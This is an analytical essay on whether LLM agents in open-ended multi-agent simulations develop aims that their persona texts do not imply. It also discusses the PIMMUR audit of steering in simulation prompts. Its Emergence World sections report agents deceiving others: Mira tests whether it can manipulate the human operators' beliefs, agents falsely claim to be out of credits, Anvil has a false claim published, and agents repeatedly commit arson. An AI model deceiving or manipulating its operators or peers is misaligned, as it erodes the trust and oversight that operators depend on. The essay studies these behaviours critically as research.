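Agents built on the same base model sometimes choose the same project every time. In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Ou (2026) gave coding agents a clean computer and told them to decide for themselves what to do. The program restarted each agent for 42 rounds, and in each round the agent set a new goal based on what it had already made. Every time Ou started again from an empty machine, Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, built a to-do list. Claude's programming language varied.

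These are lasting projects without a persona, and their topics were more consistent than those of Szeider's GPT-5 agents. But Ou does not say how many times he restarted the experiment. He also points out that a computer with a terminal already suggests writing software, so the surroundings had already narrowed the model's choice considerably.

When Ou told Claude to spend roughly 80% of its effort on improving existing work and 20% on exploring, it went deeper into the mathematics of cellular automata, the family of systems that includes the Game of Life. Without this guideline, it added one shallow feature after another. This is a single informal comparison, but it suggests that a guideline can shape a project without naming a subject.

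Ou's agents had to choose a goal because their instructions required one. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, likewise built a step into their program where the agent sets its own task. They found that the agent could propose and solve tasks, but tended to repeat them and was sensitive to prompt design. Because systems like these guarantee that the agent will have some goal, only the content of the goals and how long they last can be informative.

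In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 on identical simulated islands, without asking them for goals. Each agent spent 30 hours alone with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the program cleared the agent's conversation and reset the island. Only the agent's own files survived, so it could deliberately resume an activity only if it had left itself notes.

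Several agents without a persona took up projects. One laid out figures on the ground, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat, in 25 consecutive hourly sessions. At the start of a session, it read its list of earlier figures and chose a new one. Another agent turned a simple game of throwing and catching into increasingly difficult juggling, which it did in six different hours. The figure project continued through many more planning periods than Smallville's two-day run contained.

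Even these agents had some persona, since they shared the name Eko and a file called SOUL.md, which described them as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. This description implies that they would look for new activities, but it does not fully explain open-ended aims such as butterflies and juggling. The island explains some of the rest, because there was little to do there except climb and move a few objects. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without SOUL.md, but they shortened the system prompt too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the curiosity text.

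With SOUL.md in place, the base model still made a large difference. An AI judge rated the agents' first ten hours on four signs of play, such as inventing rules and varying an activity when repeating it. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on each sign.

The thirteen Opus agents had the same model, text and island, yet their histories diverged. Random sampling would have produced the first differences, and their notes then preserved them. The agent that specialized in ground figures was the only one that never recorded how to jump onto the raised platforms, and it never stood on one. That gap in its notes may have led it to choose projects on the ground.

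Cloos and colleagues edited such notes after the 30 hours to test their influence. When they deleted one agent's notes on making extra cubes, the average number of towers it built in an hour fell from six to two. Because the researchers had assigned the tower-building goal, the test shows that notes affect what an agent can do, but not whether they also affect what it chooses to do.

### Ten identical agents on a grid

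The island agents became different without meeting. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) asked whether social interaction could also make agents different. They did not supply traits or community goals, which Cloos and colleagues note framed the agents' local goals in Project Sid, a large simulation where agents took on specialized roles. All ten of their agents ran on the same small model, Llama-2-7b-chat. At first, the agents had no personalities or memories and differed only in their identifying numbers and their random positions on a 50 by 50 grid.

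Each run lasted 100 steps. In each step, an agent wrote a message to any neighbours within five squares, rewrote a short memory of its situation, and moved one square or stayed put. The grid was empty, and an agent that moved off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge.

The agents differentiated in several ways:

- **Movement.** Agents that had been in a group often chose to stay where they were, while those that had not rarely did.
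- **Memory and messages.** Takata and colleagues used embeddings to compare the texts. Memories differed widely between agents, while messages gathered around a few shared topics.
- **Vocabulary.** Agents invented caves, hills, treasure and trees, and these words spread among neighbours. Hashtags such as #cooperation spread in the same way, and one group used its set until step 34.
- **Emotion.** A classifier found mostly joy in the messages, with occasional rises in fear, sadness or anger that some neighbours shared.
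- **Personality.** On the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 types, nine agents began as INFJ and one as INTJ. By the end there were five types, four agents being ISTJ and three ENTJ.

The personality result is less dramatic than it sounds. The agents initially scored close to the midpoint on three of the test's four scales, so a few changed answers could give an agent a different type. The test prompt also included each agent's latest memory, and a memory about leading an expedition would probably encourage answers typical of a leader.

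Takata and colleagues included a control in which agents could not exchange messages, and ran it and each wider communication range ten times. Agents that could talk ended up with a greater variety of personality types, which supports the claim that interaction increases differences. But ENTJ was the most common final type in every condition, including the control, so agents did not need to talk to shift away from their initial INFJ type.

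Agents can differ in style or test scores without having different aims. *OpenLife* (2026) makes a similar distinction for six agents that ran for much longer and exchanged messages on Discord. Their self-directed writing diverged in content, which *OpenLife* attributes to differences in concerns and behaviour and "not a stable personality". An agent might write about one concern for weeks without trying to achieve anything.

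The closest the agents on the grid came to a lasting aim was a treasure hunt. After the first step, agent 0 wrote in its memory that it had no specific goal. At step 10 it suggested that the field might hide a treasure or a secret, and at step 16 it claimed that the trees formed a pattern like a map. By step 100, its memory described an alliance of all ten agents searching for the treasure, with rotating leadership and rules for making decisions. Agent 0 proposed that it lead the investigation of the trees.

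With no persona text to supply this aim, the base model probably drew it from stories and games in which a group explores a mysterious field. The program helped to preserve the aim because each new memory was a rewrite of the previous one together with the neighbours' messages, so a treasure mentioned in both was likely to appear again. Takata and colleagues print only two of agent 0's memories and do not report whether its movements were related to the search. The agents could talk about the treasure and walk around the grid, but it contained no treasure or trees to investigate.

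## Projects that the persona text does not seem to imply

When agents without personas hunt for treasure, a persona cannot be the source of the aim. When an agent with a persona takes up an aim that seems unrelated to it, someone still has to show that the persona did not lead to the aim. The best-known possible examples are Mira and Flora, two agents in Emergence World. According to press accounts, they became a couple, set fire to public buildings and parted when Mira voted for its own removal. Emergence AI also reports that Mira began to experiment on the humans who ran the simulation.

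The persona text is a small part of what the base model receives. Behaviour it doesn't explain may come from the tool descriptions, the survival rules, other agents' messages or the model's own habits, and a researcher has to check all of these before concluding that an aim was not implied.

### Which world the events belong to

All five worlds used the same roles, so each had a Mira and Flora. Infobae's *El experimento más extraño con IA* (2026) places the couple in the world where every agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* places them in the mixed world. The paper by Akkil and colleagues mentions neither the couple nor the vote, but its records fit the mixed world better. In the reported Gemini run, all ten original agents were alive at the end, so nobody can have voted Mira out. In the mixed run, seven agents died, and the paper counts removal by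 vote as a death. Mira and Flora also ran on Gemini in the mixed world, which may explain why the two worlds were confused.

This argument by elimination has a gap, because an unreported run of the Gemini world could also have lost its Mira. The fires are easier to assign to a world, because the paper's crime counts and log extracts both show a long series of them in the mixed world. The experiments on humans can't be assigned to a particular world, because Emergence AI attributes them to Mira without saying which world she was in, and any of the five Miras could have carried them out.

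### The fires in the mixed world

The role texts for Flora and Mira don't mention fire. Flora, the resource strategist, is supposed to control the flow of credits, push for taxes and penalties, and use its resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals". Mira, the behaviour analyst, is supposed to run social experiments on other agents and publish the results.

Akkil and colleagues list the violations each agent committed in the mixed world. The counts add up to their stated total of 237 if one column covers only punches and threats, and the headings below are based on that reading.

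| Agent | Base model | Punches and threats | Thefts | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Gemini 3 Flash | 77 | 9 | 28 |
| Mira | Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 11 | 25 |
| Anchor | Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The other seven | Claude, Grok or GPT-5-mini | 14 | 4 | 0 |

Anchor committed three violations and Blackbox nine, although a reader of the role texts would probably have picked one of them as the worst offender. Anchor's text recommends physical confrontation, and Blackbox's tells it to take what it can.

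Flora kept setting fires for more than a week, long enough to count as a project. An extract from the logs has three buildings burning on day 4 and twelve on day 12. It puts the total at 56, twice the figure in the table. The higher number may be right, because by day 10 Kade had already accused Flora of burning 27 buildings, but it is suspiciously close to the 55 fires the table gives for the whole town.

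Both agents' instructions about arson were weaker than the explicit ban that Infobae describes. The shared prompt warns against violence and theft but not arson, and the town's original constitution does not mention arson either. The only warning is in the description of the arson tool, which calls arson an extreme criminal act, then adds "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". For a base model that is writing a character, this is more like a description of when the character would commit arson than a ban. After a quarrel or a lost vote, the model can easily write Flora as a character who meets the condition.

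The survival rules explain the fires less well, because Akkil and colleagues list no credits or energy as a reward for burning a building. Arson may still have crudely fitted the town's values. Under the constitution, only changes to the state of the world count as action, and a fire makes such a change by closing a building for four hours.

The base model has the clearest connection with the fires. All three agents that set them ran on Gemini, and nobody burned anything in the Claude world, where the same roles ran on Claude. But Anchor, one of the three, set only two fires, so the model alone doesn't explain the campaign. The roles, the exchanges between Mira and Flora, or chance may also have contributed.

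Flora's arson is an open aim under the role text, since fire is one of many ways to destabilize rivals. Mira's arson is unimplied. A behaviour analyst might burn a building to see how the neighbours react, but no published extract describes a fire as an experiment. If the arson tool's description counts as part of the text, Mira's arson is also open.

### The couple and the vote

SAN reports that Mira and Flora tagged each other as romantic partners. Neither role text mentions romance, but the designers encouraged it in the prompt that all agents shared. They listed kissing and flirting among the ways to restore an agent's influence, one of four needs that the program tracks, and told agents to show strong feelings through physical action. "Romantic partner" was one of 20 labels that an agent could attach to another. The program then included the label and a rationale for it in later prompts,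 so the base model's input repeatedly described the two as a couple.

SAN also says the label linked the partners' long-term memories. Akkil and colleagues describe no such link, only tools that let two agents in the same place share a memory. If Mira and Flora did drive each other on, they could have done it through ordinary conversation.

Emergence AI reports that Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and, in its diary, called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The Indian news site ThePrint describes the vote as suicide and reports that Mira's last message to Flora was "See you in the permanent archive". It also quotes the Guardian's report that other agents, worried about the pair's behaviour, had drafted an "agent removal act".

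That last detail means that removing Mira was the other agents' project, to which Mira contributed a single vote. Under the constitution, a proposal needs votes from 70% of all agents, or seven in a town of ten. If Mira's vote was the seventh, six other agents had already supported the proposal. Some residents may have died by then, which would lower these numbers, but other agents would still have cast most of the votes.

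That action is nevertheless the hardest to trace to any instruction. The role text gives no reason for it, and the shared prompt sets the opposite goal, to live and thrive. Two tendencies of language models may help explain it. One is the excessive cooperativeness that Park and colleagues noticed in Smallville, of which a vote for one's own removal could be an extreme case. The other is following familiar plots. SAN calls the pair "the AI Bonnie and Clyde", and the human writing used to train base models contains many doomed couples whose crimes end in a farewell. Mira's diary entry fits that plot, so it is poor evidence of a reason that existed before the model wrote it.

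### Experiments that come closer to the role text

Mira tested whether posts on the public noticeboard could manipulate what the human operators believed. Emergence AI presents these experiments as showing an awareness of the simulation's limits that it had not explicitly programmed.

Mira's role text explains its experiments on the human operators better than it explains any other behaviour reported about Mira. The designers told Mira to run social experiments, spread strategic information and document its hypotheses, methods and results. They intended the subjects to be other agents, so only the use of human subjects was new. The operators were not hard to find, since the shared prompt includes a promise of secrets "in Emergence World and beyond" and the name of the company whose model powers each agent, and the agents could search the internet. Experimenting is therefore a stated aim,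 though the text leaves open whether the operators could be subjects. The company gives no dates or number of posts, so it is unclear whether the tests went on long enough to form a project.

A less famous case from the Claude world departs further from the role text. The text for Anvil, the capability architect, is about testing tools and removing friction. Anvil instructed Spark, the innovation leader, to publish a claim they both knew to be false, as part of a numbered experiment on how the population would respond. Akkil and colleagues found eleven messages or other actions that coordinated two such experiments. These would follow from Mira's text but not from Anvil's. However, the agents had added articles on falsifiability to the town's laws, and according to Akkil and colleagues these articles rewarded such tests. Anchor's first-day rule on testable claims was of this sort. Anvil's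 aim therefore seems to have come from legislation that other agents wrote during the run.

The survival rules also explain a habit that no role text prescribes. Agents told their neighbours that they were out of credits and about to shut down, although the program's ledger showed credits in their accounts. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases in the Claude world, seven in the mixed world, four in the Grok world and three in the Gemini world. In one of the Grok cases, Mira announced that it was dying while it held about 15 credits. The habit's recurrence in four differently composed towns suggests that it arose from the agents' shared need for credits to recharge, although Mira's case alone could also be read as one of its trust tests.

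### Stances that override an identity

An agent's opinions can also depart from its persona. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (Liu, 2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which simulated agents formed stances that could override their preset identities and then reorganized the boundaries of their communities. Liu summarizes the study in half a sentence, omits its design, number of agents and effect size, and groups it with work that observes individuality without explaining the mechanism. The summary supports the claim that such departures can happen, but gives no basis for estimating how often they do.

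A stance is also different from a project. Suppose Smallville's designers had written that Tom Moreno opposed Sam Moore's candidacy, and by the second evening Tom was praising Sam to his customers. His stance would contradict his seed, but he would have a new project only if he then campaigned for Sam over several days. Klaus Mueller could also change his mind about gentrification and keep working on the same paper, with a different conclusion.

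An agent's stance can depart from its persona for at least two reasons. The base model may have leanings from its training that show through any persona, or the stance may develop through conversation, much as an account in the live restart by Alisch and colleagues took up another agent's contacts along with its memory. Researchers could separate the two by asking each agent for its view before it has spoken to anyone. If the answer already contradicts the persona, conversation cannot be the cause. The same check would work for projects if researchers asked about the agent's plans for the week.

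### Moltbook's hidden persona files

On Moltbook, outsiders usually can't compare an agent with its persona because the operator keeps the persona file. Visitors see only a display name, a short biography and the posts. Wilson and colleagues could make the comparison for the agents they ran themselves, but Roytburg and Ippolito had to work from the public material.

If an account spends a month founding a religion, its persona file might contain an instruction to found one, a fondness for theology, or nothing on the subject. The operator might also have suggested the idea in a private message. The posts could look the same in every case, so nobody can use the account as an example of an aim the persona didn't imply or as proof of how strongly personas work. For the same reason, counting Moltbook posts cannot reveal what share of the site's projects goes beyond the persona files.

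Reconstructing the persona from the posts is circular. If an account posts about theology for a month, the reconstructed persona will include an interest in theology, which then appears to explain the posts. The posts can show how long an account kept to a subject and whether it took up the subject after an exchange with another account.

Operators could allow a stronger test while keeping their persona files private at first. When an account starts, its operator would publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code computed from the text. Even a small edit to the text would change the code. Once the operator released the file, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the text had not changed. The record would still lack private messages from the operator.

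### An audit of prompts and purposes

Even when researchers publish every prompt, a result that looks spontaneous can come from a sentence they wrote. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) examines how common this is. Its September 2026 version covers 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. The name stands for six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another and keep memories. Their instructions should control them as little as possible and not reveal what the experiment is about, and researchers should check their results against data on real people. Of the work reviewed, 91.1% broke at least one requirement, and only 14 studies clearly met all six.

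To test whether models are unaware of a study's purpose, the auditors gave the studies' instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked each model to infer the purpose. The models were right in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in a pilot review. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable, though part of the rise may be due to the different sample, since the pilot covered only 39 papers.

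The same six models also judged whether the instructions steered agents unnecessarily, and on average they objected to 50.6% of them. The abstract says these prompts had constraints that "pre-determined the outcome", but the models answered a weaker question, whether a prompt contained anything that could steer agents towards the behaviour under study. The models also disagreed widely, with GPT-5.6 Terra objecting to 72% of the studies and Gemini 3.7 Flash to 27%. When compared with a human verdict on 33 simulations, the models averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

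Personas caused some of this disagreement. The models often flagged prompts that gave an agent personality traits, while human experts considered such traits necessary for a varied population. Both have a point, because a persona describes an agent and also steers it. The auditors resolve this by looking at the research question. In a public goods game, where players choose how much to put into a common pot, making most agents selfish would spoil a study of how people in general behave but would be appropriate in a study of how selfish people play.

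Ten of the 576 studies concern open-ended agent societies, the category closest to Smallville and Emergence World. The models guessed the purpose of these studies in only a quarter of attempts, perhaps because they do not copy a famous experiment. But only 37.5% of those with usable prompts passed the test for steering. For long-running projects, suggestive instructions therefore look like a bigger danger than agents guessing what the researchers want. Ten studies is a small sample, however, and the auditors exempt studies that examine only how a group of machines behaves, without drawing conclusions about people. Much of Emergence World would be exempt.

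### Five group effects on rerunning

The auditors also reran five published simulations after changing the parts that broke their requirements.

| Group effect | Original set-up | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in fake news | Agents told to show confirmation bias | Instruction removed | Believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Balanced friendships and enmities | Agents told who was whose friend or enemy | Agents had to infer this from group discussion | Balanced groups of three fell from 61% to 34% |
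| Accurate retelling in a game of telephone | Agents told to be "as accurately as possible" faithful to the message | Instruction removed | Messages lost their meaning faster |
| Following the herd | Agents told how many others chose each answer | Round-table discussion | Agents changed their answers less readily |
| Popular agents attracting more friends | Agents told how many friends each agent had | One-to-one conversations | Effect remained |

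The fake-news result shows how literally a model can take a prompt. With the original instruction, agents copied the sentence about confirmation bias into their reasoning and endorsed the story. Without it, the effect was smaller and agents more often asked for independent verification, but a third of them still believed the story at the end.

The telephone game comes closest to a reversal. Once the auditors had removed the demand for accuracy, they could not detect a difference between the loss of meaning and the loss among agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, though this does not show that there is none. The fifth effect persisted when the simulation was rerun, with a network of much the same shape. The abstract's claim that such effects "often vanish or reverse" also rests on a selected group, because the auditors chose simulations that had released complete code and broke either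 the rule on control or the one on unawareness. Effects in the other 571 studies might persist more often.

The auditors changed the friendship experiment in stages. Letting the agents talk made almost no difference. Giving them varied personas lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 percentage points, and hiding the experiment's purpose brought the total drop to 26 points. This is one of the few experiments that add personas to agents that had none. The personas changed the group's behavior, but none of the five reruns followed an individual agent's aims over time.

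The auditors' rule for excessive control is still useful for individual aims. They object to an instruction if the simulation would run without it but the reported effect would probably disappear. In Emergence World, the designers could delete the words about destruction, revenge and chaos from the arson tool's description, leave the tool in place and repeat the mixed world several times. If Flora and Mira then stopped burning buildings, those words would explain much of the arson, even if there is little about fire in the role texts. The auditors acknowledge that this kind of rerun is more accurate than judging an instruction by reading it, which they had to do for most of the 576 studies.

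### What "implied" can mean

On a strict view, an agent's prompt and training imply everything it sets out to do, so searching for unimplied aims is misguided. What a base model writes for Flora depends on its training, on random sampling and on the whole prompt, including memories, messages and tools. Sampling selects among the possible words but adds no aims. On this view, an "unimplied" aim is one that a reader failed to foresee.

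This view has much in its favour. It correctly explains why behaviour nobody explicitly programmed need not come from the agent's own will. Akkil and colleagues also cite a proof by Wolf and colleagues that a prompt of limited length can draw out any behaviour to which a base model assigns a positive probability. A model that can write a convincing arsonist already had that ability before anyone created Flora.

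The strict view fits every possible outcome. If Flora had spent two weeks planting trees, its defenders could have said that the prompt and training implied that project too. The view also can't distinguish an aim that came from the role text from one that came from a tool description, because it treats both as parts of the same cause. It can be tested only if someone records, before the run, which aims the text makes likely.

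Forecasters could do this with different amounts of information. In an invented example, one group reads the shared prompt without the tool descriptions and gives a 2% chance that Flora will burn buildings on three or more days. A second group also reads Flora's role text and still gives 2%. A third also reads the tool descriptions and gives 6%, and a fourth, which also knows how Gemini behaved in earlier runs, gives 48%. Adding the role text doesn't change the forecast, adding the tool descriptions triples it, and adding the model's record multiplies it by eight. These factors could change if the groups received the texts in another order, as the shares of persona and memory did in the transplants. The forecasts would also have to be reliable across many agents, so that roughly half of the aims rated at 48% appear.

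A recorded forecast also prevents anyone from choosing the strangest agent afterwards and treating it as typical. The five worlds had 50 agents in total. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing something no reader would expect, the probability of at least one such surprise would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. On these assumptions, a bizarre episode somewhere in Emergence World was likely, even if nobody could have guessed it would involve Mira.

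The commitment has to be precise. Liu predicts that identical agents in a shared society will behave less and less alike, and accepts that the hypothesis fails if no significant effect appears "after adequate runtime". The protocol calls for at least 500 steps but sets no upper limit, so a supporter could always respond to a failure by asking for more. The PIMMUR auditors registered their plan in June 2026 and later published five changes to it, with reasons. One change broadened the search terms after a trial search had missed papers they knew. Simulation designers could register their role texts and forecasts in the same way, so that readers could see any later changes.

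Much of the dispute disappears once both sides specify which text they mean. The four grades of aim concern only the persona seed. Mira's fires can follow from the whole prompt and the model's training even if the persona seed doesn't imply them. Someone who holds the strict view can make a forecast too, by running the same simulation many times and counting how often an aim appears. This would take many runs, because an aim with a 5% chance of appearing in any one run has about a 60% chance of not appearing in the first ten.
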